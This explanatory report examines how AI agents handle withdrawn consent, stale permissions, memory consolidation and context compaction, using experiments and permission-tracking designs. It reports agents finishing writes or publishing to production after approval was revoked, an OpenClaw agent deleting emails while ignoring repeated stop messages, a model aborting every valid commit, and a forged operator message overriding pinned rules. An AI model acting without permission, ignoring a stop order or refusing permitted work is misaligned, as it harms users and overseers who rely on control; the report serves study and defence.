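Ana's agent at least received the email about Rosa's card. Many changes in consent never arrive as a message, and an agent may carry on even when one does. Santos-Grueiro tested both problems by ending agents' permission partway through a task and counting how often they finished it anyway.

### Eighteen tasks with a change in the middle

Each task required an agent to read some records, prepare a lasting change and write it to a service. Every agent had standing instructions that allowed the change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held.

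After the agent took its first step towards the change, the owner of the service intervened. Sometimes the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the run the agent belonged to. Other times the owner changed a fact the approval depended on, such as the version of a record or whether earlier work was ready.

In the silent condition, nobody told the agent that permission had changed. In the notice condition, a factual message about the change came with the result of the agent's preparation step. In the status condition, the agent got no message but could use a tool to look up the current status at any time.

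Each of the five models faced two different changes in each of the 18 tasks, for 36 runs per model in each condition. The table shows how many times each model completed the task by making a change it no longer had permission to make.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs where it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
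| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused 107 of the model's 288 planned runs across the whole study, under a cybersecurity category that also catches harmless work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are a skewed sample.

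Inability to do the tasks doesn't explain the low numbers under the notice condition. When nothing changed, GPT and Sonnet each completed all 72 of their runs, Fable completed all 46 that its provider answered, and Gemma completed 70. Only Qwen, a small and fairly old model, struggled, completing 55.

### What the agents could have found out

In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the agent had no way to discover that the owner had withdrawn the approval or cancelled the run, because its ordinary tools couldn't show it. GPT completed 17 of these 22, Sonnet and Gemma 21 each, Qwen 15, and Fable all 11 that its provider answered. These runs are like Ana deciding to stay at home and telling only her sister. A more capable model would have done no better unless it had refused to act at all.

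The agent could discover the other 14 changes with its normal reading and waiting tools, much as reloading the airline's page would reveal the $430 fare. Even so, GPT went ahead in eight of the 14, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable went ahead in six of the 11 that its provider answered. Some may have looked and carried on anyway, but results from the status tool suggest most didn't look.

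GPT consulted that tool after the permission change in almost every run, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to two. Sonnet consulted it in only a third of its runs, and its total fell from 30 to 22. Sonnet made no unauthorized changes once it received a notice, so it could evidently follow the rule but usually didn't check whether permission had changed.

Checking didn't always prevent unauthorized changes. Fable used the tool in 13 of its 27 answered runs and made an unauthorized change in 18, including one where it didn't finish the task, so at least four runs had both. In those runs, Fable may have checked only after making the change.

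GPT's habit of checking also leads it to abort changes unnecessarily when it can't check. In a separate experiment, Santos-Grueiro gave the models 54 invented tasks and made them choose between committing a change and aborting it, without letting them look anything up. When nothing was wrong, GPT still aborted all 54, explaining that it needed to validate the approval again.

### When the agent receives a notice

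A notice nearly eliminated unauthorized completions for the three strongest models, but not for Gemma and Qwen, whose remaining failures have different causes. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model sent the final write together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive. This is as if Ana's agent submitted the payment at the same time as it asked the airline to hold the seats.

To allow for this, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which the notice came before any write. Across 32 such pairs, Gemma completed the task without permission in all 32 runs without a notice and in eight of the 32 with one. Those eight are clear cases of an agent receiving the information and going ahead anyway. Across 22 pairs, Qwen completed the task without permission in 14 runs without a notice and in three with one.

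The experiment with 54 invented tasks was a more direct test. The environment explicitly notified the model that its record was no longer valid, and the model had to commit or abort.

| Model | Committed after an explicit warning | Committed when nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
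| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

Qwen committed almost everything. The other models rarely broke a rule, but the last column suggests that this is because they usually aborted. Fable distinguished the two situations best, though again only on the runs that its provider answered. The option to commit was named "safe_commit", which may have influenced the models.

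Older models could read an order to stop, repeat it back and keep working. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents run a harmless health check on a server that took several commands. After the first or second command, the agent received a message that the operator had halted the operation and that it should issue no further commands.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop after the halt in any of their 40 runs. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job. They acknowledged the halt in all 20 runs where it arrived as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it in the 20 where it came at the end of a command's output. On the same server, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs.

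The notice in Santos-Grueiro's service tasks also arrived in a tool result, and GPT, Fable and Sonnet nearly always respected it. This looks like progress since GPT-4o, but the comparison is loose because the newer models' instructions included a rule about approvals, while the older models were given only a task.

### Successful tasks without permission

Benchmarks usually reward an agent for reaching the right final state, so an agent can pass even if it had no permission to act. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a well-known test of agents in a simulated shop, and added an account approval that its owner could revoke and a tool for checking that approval. The tasks were changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order.

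When the owner revoked the approval just before the agent's first change, GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made the change in all 12 of their runs. τ-bench's official scorer gave all 12 full marks because it only compares the shop's database with the expected result. Whenever an agent checked the approval and found it was gone, it left the account unchanged. A company choosing an agent by its τ-bench score couldn't tell whether the agent makes this check.

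In the coding tasks, which had more at stake, agents fixed old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested their fix and published it to production, the live version. The release service revoked the production approval after the agent had read it. In one version of these tasks, the service checked only that the code and its destination were still as expected. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production without approval in all 12 of their runs, and their code passed its tests every time.

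In another version, the service also checked the approval and refused the release. In 11 of 12 runs, the agents then published to staging, a separate copy for trying things out, for which they had a separate approval. In the remaining run, the agent stopped. Ana would want her agent to switch to a permitted task in the same way if she withdrew permission to book a hotel but still wanted it to draft a shortlist. However, the release instructions named staging as the fallback, so the agents didn't have to think of it themselves. The instructions also included a command for checking their approval, but none of the three models used it before first trying to publish.

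Agents were less reliable at finding a permitted route in the service tasks. In 42 runs per model, the agent could still finish properly after a refusal, for example by getting a fresh approval for the new version of a record. GPT did so in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable's provider answered only 29 of the 42 runs, and Fable finished all of those properly.

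An agent's own action can end its permission. In a test with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, someone had approved two writes for version 7 of a record, and all five models sent both in one message. The first write moved the record to version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second, but LangChain carried it out anyway. The same could happen with Ana's agent if she approves two purchases because there is $800 in the account. The first purchase would change the balance she relied on when she approved the second.

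These small experiments show that capable agents can behave this way, but not how often deployed agents do. Each service task ran once per condition for each change, the tasks were synthetic, and the coding test used only two bugs.

### Changes that people imply but never state

People often say something that ends an earlier arrangement without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such cases, each hidden in up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) of everyday conversation with an assistant.

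In a Type I conflict, the earlier and later statements are about the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland, but never says that she has moved. In a Type II conflict, a change in one fact makes another no longer true. A user who cycles to work says months later that he broke his leg playing basketball. He doesn't mention the bicycle, but the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling this week.

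Each case comes with three questions. The first asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes it does, such as by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third asks for a plan that depends on the fact, such as how to commute this week, without mentioning the bicycle or the leg.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ordinary models when the benchmark came out in May 2026, with 55.2% overall. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

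| The question | Gemini, Type I | Gemini, Type II | GPT-5.4, Type I | GPT-5.4, Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact holds | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Asks for a plan that depends on it | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

When asked whether the user had moved, Gemini usually answered correctly, but most of the time it still accepted a request that assumed she hadn't.

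Chao and colleagues also tested memory systems that retrieve whichever stored entries seem relevant. One of them, LightMem, often retrieved the newer statement and still gave a wrong answer. This happened in 78.6% of the planning questions where it had found the new evidence, and in 99% of the questions worded as if the old fact were still true. LightMem ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often newer systems would fail.

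Scores have risen a good deal since May. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write the answers and other model calls audit them. Their system scored 68.6%, and 73.6% after they added a step that looks for changed facts and checks whether the answer still relies on the old ones.

*TRACE* (2026) reports results on Type II conflicts for a Gemini model with a memory that tracks whether each entry is still valid. The model scored about 90% in two of three groups of cases, compared with 70% to 78% for a static baseline. Questions that take the old fact for granted were no harder for it than the others, and it got 92% and 91% of them right in the two groups. Nearly every model failed such questions in May, but the set-ups differ too much to rank these systems.

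Outdated assumptions are harder to catch when an answer relies on them without stating them. Suppose a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas. A list of Seattle parks would depend on the old address without stating it. When Sun and He had GPT-5.5 check draft answers to open-ended requests like this one, it caught only 38% of the outdated assumptions. Similarly, an agent that reports it has "completed the car-hire form" doesn't mention that it relied on Luis's consent, so a second model reading the report might see nothing wrong.

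### From facts about a person to permissions

The STALE results apply most directly to permissions that depend on facts about the user. Suppose Luis had let the agent send his travel plans to his employer's travel desk, and later wrote that he was enjoying his new job. He hasn't withdrawn the permission, but the desk he had in mind no longer belongs to his employer. An agent that misses such a change in a user's life will presumably also miss its effect on the user's permissions.

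A request can also take old consent for granted, just as a question can take an old fact for granted. Ana might write, "Since you've got everyone's passport numbers, fill in the car-hire form too." Her message assumes that Luis's consent still covers this use. If the agent acts on that assumption, it will ignore the limit he set, even though it has that limit on record.

In STALE, the assistant should replace the old belief with an intelligent guess about the new one, but guessing works less well with consent. If Luis writes that he has had enough of companies losing his data, that is a reason to pause and ask him about his passport number, not proof that he has withdrawn his consent for the flight. And no inference about his life can give the agent a permission he hasn't granted. A model could therefore score 100% on STALE and still handle permissions badly by being too confident about what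 people would want.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested how five memory systems handle stored rules rather than facts about people. Each system received a revoked policy along with its replacement. None withheld the revoked policy by default, and agents acted on it.

An outdated entry can mislead a model even when the model also sees the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When one statement was current and the other three were irrelevant, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one irrelevant statement with an outdated version of the current one. Accuracy fell to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B and 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

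General knowledge may explain part of the effect. For example, one outdated statement correctly gave Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and its replacement incorrectly gave Thomas Kyd. A passport permission has no well-known answer that could conflict with an update. But the test contexts were tiny and included an explicit rule about which statement to follow, whereas an agent's memory of Ana's family is much messier.

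### Instructions that change during a task

Users revise their instructions far more often than they withdraw consent, and two benchmarks measure how well agents adapt to these revisions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents working on a website while the user interrupts to add a requirement, make a correction or remove a condition. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on sites for shopping, maps, software projects and other uses. By default, the user interrupts when the agent is 60% of the way through the original task.

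When a requirement was added mid-task, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 actions of the interruption, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44% and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions, and an agent that hadn't adjusted by then rarely did so later.

On the websites, an agent could acknowledge a change without acting on it, a failure that a text conversation would hide. One agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user told it to start from Randyland, another place in the city. In a failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field, and so report times for the wrong route. In a correct run, it changed the field and recalculated the route. An agent could fail to respect Luis's limit in the same way if it replied "understood" but left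 his number in a half-completed car-hire form.

Opus did better when the interruption came later, apparently because it could reuse its work. It completed 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues report that weaker models did worse with later interruptions, as their earlier work got in the way more. The result for weaker models is doubtful, because the published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

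InterruptBench tests an easier case than withdrawn consent in one respect: its interruptions never invalidate the agent's earlier work, and its "retractions" only remove conditions from the task. Removing a condition usually gives the agent more freedom, as when Ana decides that she no longer needs a sea view. Agents that never received the retraction often succeeded anyway. Withdrawn consent removes something the agent was allowed to do, and may also require it to undo what it has done.

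IntentFlux, a benchmark from *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It takes tasks with checkable answers, including programming, mathematics and calls to software tools, and spreads each over a conversation in which a simulated user replaces some details and withdraws some conditions. It includes a withdrawn condition only if still obeying it would make the result wrong.

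All eight models did much worse when the user kept changing the request than when they received the final request in one message. In the hardest conversations, the share of tasks with full marks fell from 59.2% to 18.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 60.8% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 63.2% to 26.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, because in conversations of equal length, the average score was 0.734 out of 1 when the user stated the whole task first and changed nothing, compared with 0.469 when the user kept changing the request.

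The models often left out conditions that the user had withdrawn but still got the task wrong. In tool calls, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place. For example, if Ana changed the date of the flight home, the agent might enter it as the date of the flight out.

Zhang and colleagues then gave one model an exact list of what the user currently wanted, but left the old conversation in view. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still below the 0.778 it scored when it saw only the final request. So an agent with a perfect record of what Ana wants now may still act on what she said this morning.

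The loss may be smaller when agents act. Simple tool-calling tasks were an exception in IntentFlux, with scores rising slightly as the conversations got harder. In a live environment with deliveries and travel bookings, changes of mind lowered the partial-credit score by about a tenth of a point on the same scale but didn't change the share of fully completed tasks. The loss in partial credit disappeared when the simulated user restated the whole request at the end. An agent could use this by repeating Ana's current wishes back to her before it pays.

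### Missing information, not looking and not acting

A better model will not fix a failure caused by missing information. When the owner withdrew approval without saying so and no tool could show the change, even a careful agent could not have noticed it. The model also has no chance to notice a change when a framework holds a purchase for approval and then completes it without calling the model again. Only the surrounding system can fix these failures, by notifying the agent of the change or by checking permission itself.

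The most striking weakness of the strong models is that they fail to check whether permission has changed. Sonnet could have checked with its status tool and the coding agents with their status command, and all of them were already able to respond to a change. GPT checked almost every time in the service tasks, which shows that a current model can do so, although in the coding tasks it too tried to publish before checking. Qwen tended to prepare and write in one message, which left it no chance to check in between.

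Agents are much more likely to act on a change they have seen if someone states it plainly. GPT, Fable and Sonnet nearly always respect a clear notice that arrives before they write. The failures in STALE and IntentFlux occur when the model has all the information it needs but must work out which parts still apply. In some of these failures, the model doesn't recognise the change. In others, it recognises the change but doesn't use it, such as when it correctly says that the user has moved and then plans her week in the old city.

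On this evidence, Ana's message cancelling the hotel is the change her agent is most likely to handle well, if it arrives before the payment. The agent is less likely to handle the fare increase well, because it has to think of checking the price again. Luis's limit looks clear when he sends it, but by evening the agent may have received 40 more messages, and it may still have an older note saying that his passport number is available for the trip.

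## How should an agent's memory hold permissions so that stale ones show?

By evening, Ana's agent may no longer have Luis's limit in its memory, in which case it can't respect it. Its context window has filled up, and the harness has replaced the afternoon's messages with a summary that covers the flights and the hotel but may leave out his sentence about the passport number.

### Summer Yue's inbox

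Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost part of her inbox this way in February 2026. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had been trying out OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks, and it had gained her trust on small tasks. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

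Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete emails in bulk, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed its processes. She had learned little about this risk from the agent's weeks of good behavior, because the test inbox was too small to cause the problem.

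Yue was explaining a single incident after the fact. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested her explanation by having an agent review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not act until told to. Once the text passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message such as "continue" told the agent to resume. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary had left out the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

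The summary could also misstate the task. In one session, it described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions. This may be why repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction helped only partly, reducing the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

### What compaction drops

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the same effect in seven models and nine tasks. In each task, the agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company or never to spend more than $100. It then does other work until someone asks for something the rule forbids. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. They broke the spending limit, the rule closest to Ana's, in 43%.

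The models never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke 38% of those that had been dropped. Some of these runs came from tests in which Chen had tried to get the rule left out. When three other AI judges rechecked 81 runs, the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

Chen also ruled out the length of the text as the cause, at least for one model, GLM-5.1. The model obeyed the rule throughout a long uncompacted conversation but broke it in 60% of runs when given a summary that left the rule out. When Chen put the rule back into that summary, the rate fell back to zero. GLM also broke rules in 53% of runs with summaries written by DeepSeek, compared with 7% with its own. A company that uses a careful model as its agent and a cheaper one to write the summaries could therefore lose much of the benefit of the careful model.

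The effect also depended on how the rule had reached the agent:

| Where the rule came from | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| The system message, which the developer writes and the harness keeps whole | 0 points |
| A standing instruction from the user | 50 points |
| An entry in the agent's memory | 45 points |
| The output of a tool | 33 points |

People's consent nearly always reaches the agent by one of the three unsafe routes. Ana types her limit in a user message, and the agent reads Luis's limit in an email fetched by a tool.

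Their limits are also the kind that models follow only when told, since no model has been trained to treat $430 as too much for a flight. Violations of ordinary company rules rose by 50 points after compaction, while violations of safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number, rose by only 6, because models often refuse those requests anyway. A developer who tests an agent only on obvious dangers could therefore conclude that compaction is harmless.

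Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, which made losses more likely. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived, compared with 23% with a 15-word limit. But *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simulated office and computing tasks. Agents took unauthorized actions in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them. In these tests, a missing limit did damage only when a forbidden action was available to the agent. Yue's agent had one available, since it could delete emails as well as read them.

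In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about everyday use. They examined 44 real coding sessions in October and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, 81% of which were in the next summary. Compaction dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

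Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, and a model can continue without remembering a limit, even though it needs the limit to do the task correctly. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature by rereading its files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

The study also found that losses build up over a long task. In a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. The losses varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The study doesn't show that the losses led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started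 before the first summary. It also didn't check whether the coding agents later ignored the instructions they had lost.

### Keeping limits out of the summary

The obvious remedy is to store limits outside the text being compacted, which Chen calls pinning. The harness copies each rule into a separate store and puts it back word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious, either. They completed 99% of permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation.

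A harness has to recognise a limit before it can pin it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a separate model call to pick out users' limits and attach them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the limits in three kinds of task, whereas ordinary compaction kept 17% on average. Losing the rest still matters if one of them is Luis's. Ana's agent could reduce the risk by extracting each limit as soon as it arrives and showing it to the person who set it.

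Pinning works well for a company policy that stays the same all year, but consent changes, so a pinned permission can become stale. If Ana lowers her limit to $350 at noon, the harness has to replace the pinned $400, or it will restore the old limit after every compaction.

The harness also has to control whose messages can change the pinned text. When Chen inserted a fake operator message cancelling the pinned rules, violations rose from zero to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules only reduced this to 10%. The model can't reliably tell real updates from fake ones when both reach it as text, so Chen concludes that real updates need a separate, trusted channel.

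### When a report becomes a fact

Long-term memory can also lose the source of a claim. Many agents consolidate past conversations into short, lasting entries. The email in Ana's inbox says that cousin Rosa has agreed to pay with her own card. After consolidation, the entry might read "Rosa is paying for her ticket with her own card." That entry no longer shows that the claim came from an unknown sender, so next week the agent could treat it as Rosa's own decision.

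Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorize the later action, such as a third party's report. They then tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorized claims became entries that looked authorized, and the remaining combination stored none of those claims.

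On average, the memory writers gave 17.8% of the unauthorized claims too much authority, stored 8.2% correctly and left out the other 74%. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from leaving claims out. When Zhan and colleagues required the writers to store each claim, but didn't ask for its source, the share given too much authority rose to 55.8%.

They also gave agents entries that had lost their source, followed by a task that depended on them. The agents acted on 50.3% of unauthorized claims and 49.4% of authorized ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the text of the entry reduced the rate for unauthorized claims only to 40.5%. Attaching a separate label showing whether the claim was authorized reduced it to 5.8%, and doing both reduced it to 2.7%.

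The labels also worked when a model assigned them. In a test that ran from the original conversation to the final action, unauthorized actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed 140 permitted tasks instead of 139. But a label helps only if the agent acts on it, and GPT-5.4 mini still took a third of the unauthorized actions when it had the label but no source in the text.

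These labels are too simple for Ana's trip, because the benchmark treats anything the user says as authorized. If Ana wrote "Luis is fine with you using his passport number", her message would get the highest label, even though only Luis can give that consent. The memory needs to record whose consent it holds as well as who reported it.

### What the record should contain

Permissions should therefore have a record of their own, separate from both the summary and the agent's general notes. This is two entries as they might look at half past three:

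| Field | Luis's passport number | Ana's flights |
|---|---|---|
| Who consented | Luis | Ana |
| Scope | Enter it in the airline's forms for his flights on this trip | Buy the family's flights, at up to $400 each |
| When | Today, 3:00 p.m. | Today, 9:00 a.m. |
| Premises | Luis is still travelling | The dates and the list of travellers |
| Until | He is home (inferred) | The flights are booked (inferred) |
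| Evidence | His message, from the address Ana has saved for him | Her first message about the trip |
| Used so far | Sent to a car-hire company at noon, before he set this limit | No tickets bought |
| Status | In force; replaces the earlier note that everyone's details were available | In force |

The evidence field should link to the person's own words. If Luis said "only for the flight", it's unclear whether he would allow the number on an insurance form. Paraphrasing this as "airline use approved" omits that ambiguity, and the question can't be resolved later if the harness has kept only the paraphrase.

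The premises take more thought, because people rarely state them. Ana never said that her approval assumed the family would travel in July. The agent can start with the facts that were on the screen or in the request when she agreed, such as the dates, the travellers and the price. It shouldn't record every visible fact as a premise, or an irrelevant change, such as a new airline slogan, would put her consent in doubt.

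The "used so far" field stops the agent from using one approval twice and shows whom to tell if consent ends. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes a count of uses in the records it proposes for agent harnesses. Those records also hold the responsible person, the approval's identifier, a timestamp, labels for the source of each piece of information, and a list of entries that are no longer valid.

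Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping active approvals in a store that the agent can't edit. An agent that can rewrite its own permissions could widen them by mistake or by following instructions on a malicious web page. A separate store also protects against loss when a harness rewinds the agent after an error, which may discard the conversation since an earlier point. If Luis's message arrived after that point, the rewind would remove his limit and restore the old note, unless his limit was stored somewhere the rewind didn't affect.

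*Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), suggests six useful questions about any stored item: what gives it authority, who may use it and for what, whether it can change, where it came from, whether the system can undo its effects, and whether it is evidence, a preference, a rule or a commitment to act. The last question would help with Rosa. The email about her card is evidence that she may want to pay, so the agent should keep it in its notes and add it to the permission record only once Rosa has confirmed it herself.

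Few existing systems offer much of this. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that researchers had focused on how agents store and retrieve information and paid less attention to how agents control it, correct it or give it up.

### Signs that a permission is stale

With these fields in place, a conventional program can find many stale permissions by comparing values, without asking a model for its opinion.

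| Sign | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| The permission has expired | The end date or event with the clock and the calendar |
| The person has withdrawn consent | The entry with any later entry from the same person |
| A premise has changed | The version of the fact the person relied on with the latest version |
| The purpose is finished | The task the permission served with the list of completed tasks |
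| The recipient is new | The recipient of the next action with those in the scope |

Expiry and withdrawal are easy to look up once someone has recorded them. For a premise, the record also needs the time when the agent last checked it, as in "$380, seen at 11:40 a.m." Twenty minutes may be too long to go without rechecking a fare, but a year is probably fine for the spelling of Luis's surname.

People seldom tell an agent when a purpose is finished, such as when a holiday is over and the agent no longer needs the passport numbers. The harness can infer that the trip is over from the calendar or the return flight, and should then close the permission even if its end date is months away. Otherwise, Luis's passport number will still be available when Ana books the December trip.

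A new recipient is different because the permission itself hasn't changed. It still covers sending the number to the airline, but the agent is about to send the number to an insurer. A nightly clean-up of old permissions would never find this mismatch, because it appears only when the program compares the permission with a particular action.

Some signs that an entry is stale are too vague to catch by comparing values, like the cyclist's broken leg in the STALE benchmark. If Luis writes that he might not come after all, a model can mark his entry as needing confirmation, and the agent can stop relying on it in the meantime.

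The status "in force" means only that the system has received no withdrawal, so the date the person last confirmed the permission is worth storing with it.

### Following a change through a graph

A table of permissions doesn't show what else depends on each entry. If the fare changes, the total payment changes with it, but the hotel booking and the seat next to Luis's don't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, keep track of this with a graph, a set of linked entries in which each link means that one entry depends on another. They use three kinds of entry, or node:

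- authority nodes, which hold what the user has allowed, such as Ana's $400 limit
- evidence nodes, which hold facts from a trusted source, such as the airline's current fare
- derived nodes, which hold whatever follows from the others, such as the payment the agent is about to make.

Each node has a value and a version number that goes up when the value changes. A derived node also lists the versions of its parents, the nodes it was calculated from. If a parent now has a newer version than the one listed, the derived node is out of date, and the agent can't use it until the system recalculates it.

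A value can be up to date without being permitted, so the graph stores the two facts separately. A derived node gets its permission in one of three ways. In Inherit mode, it takes its parents' permission because it adds nothing the user would need to consider. For example, if Ana has approved a flight for Luis, filling in that flight's number on the booking form needs no further approval.

In the Bounded mode, the node has permission only while its value stays within a limit. In the Confirm mode, the user must approve the node separately because it has a consequence of its own. In the paper's example, a traveller pays for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate that gives no change, and so loses $152. Approving the flight doesn't mean approving that loss, so the agent has to ask about it.

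Ana's payment is Bounded, and its permission is a product of ones and zeros:

permission = (values are up to date) × (fare ≤ limit) × (limit is in force)

At $380, all three conditions hold, so the result is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the agent may pay. The table shows the value of each node as the fare rises.

| Node | Before the rise | After the agent sees the new fare | If Ana agrees to $430 for this flight |
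|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $380, version 1 | $430, version 2 | $430, version 2 |
| Ana's limit for this flight | $400, version 1 | $400, version 1 | $430, version 2 |
| Payment | $380, from fare 1 and limit 1 | $430, from fare 2 and limit 1 | $430, from fare 2 and limit 2 |
| Is the payment up to date? | Yes | Yes, once recalculated | Yes, once recalculated |
| Is it permitted? | Yes | No | Yes |

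The agent reads the airline's page again and the system records the new fare as version 2. The payment node still cites version 1, so the system marks it as out of date. It then recalculates the payment as $430, which is correct but more than $400. The product is now 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, so the agent may not pay.

The system updates only the node that changed and the nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this selective invalidation. Ana's approval of the hotel and Luis's consent for his passport number stay as they were, because neither depends on this fare. If the system instead cancelled every permission whenever something changed, Ana would have to repeat all of the morning's approvals after a $50 fare rise.

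Next, the system authorizes the payment if nothing is missing, or blocks it if it would break a rule that Ana can't waive, such as the airline's ban on bookings by agents. Here the only obstacle is Ana's own limit, so the system asks for the smallest set of approvals or facts that could resolve the problem, which the paper calls a minimal repair. The agent might write, "The flight now costs $430, which is $30 over your limit. Shall I book it anyway or look for another?" If Ana agrees to $430 for this flight, the limits on the other flights stay the same.

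A rise to $395 would also have made the payment node out of date, but the recalculated amount would be within the limit, so Ana wouldn't be notified. If she had instead approved one exact purchase at $380 in the Confirm mode, her approval would apply only to those versions, and a $5 rise would end it. A fare that rose and then returned to $380 would also end it, because the version number would have changed. A designer who uses this mode for everything will interrupt people over trivial changes.

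The graph accepts six kinds of update. Five come from the user, who can give, replace or withdraw a permission, confirm a particular consequence, or approve a group of related actions. The sixth records a fact from a trusted source. Nothing the agent writes can create a permission. A group can have both shared and individual details. If Ana books four relatives on one flight, a new date affects all four bookings, while a new seat for Luis affects only his.

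### How well the graph worked

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the graph on 164 simulated airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench, running three models on each task for a total of 492 runs. The agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 runs without the graph and in eight with it. With each of three existing safeguards, AgentSpec, ToolGuard and Progent, they did so in between 41 and 45 runs.

The improvement didn't come from refusing to act. On the airline tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's completion rate rose from 68% to 80% and GPT-5.6-Terra's rose from 54% to 66%, while Gemini-3.6-Flash's stayed at 72%. On the shop tasks, the rate rose by about two points for GPT and Gemini and fell by about two and a half for DeepSeek.

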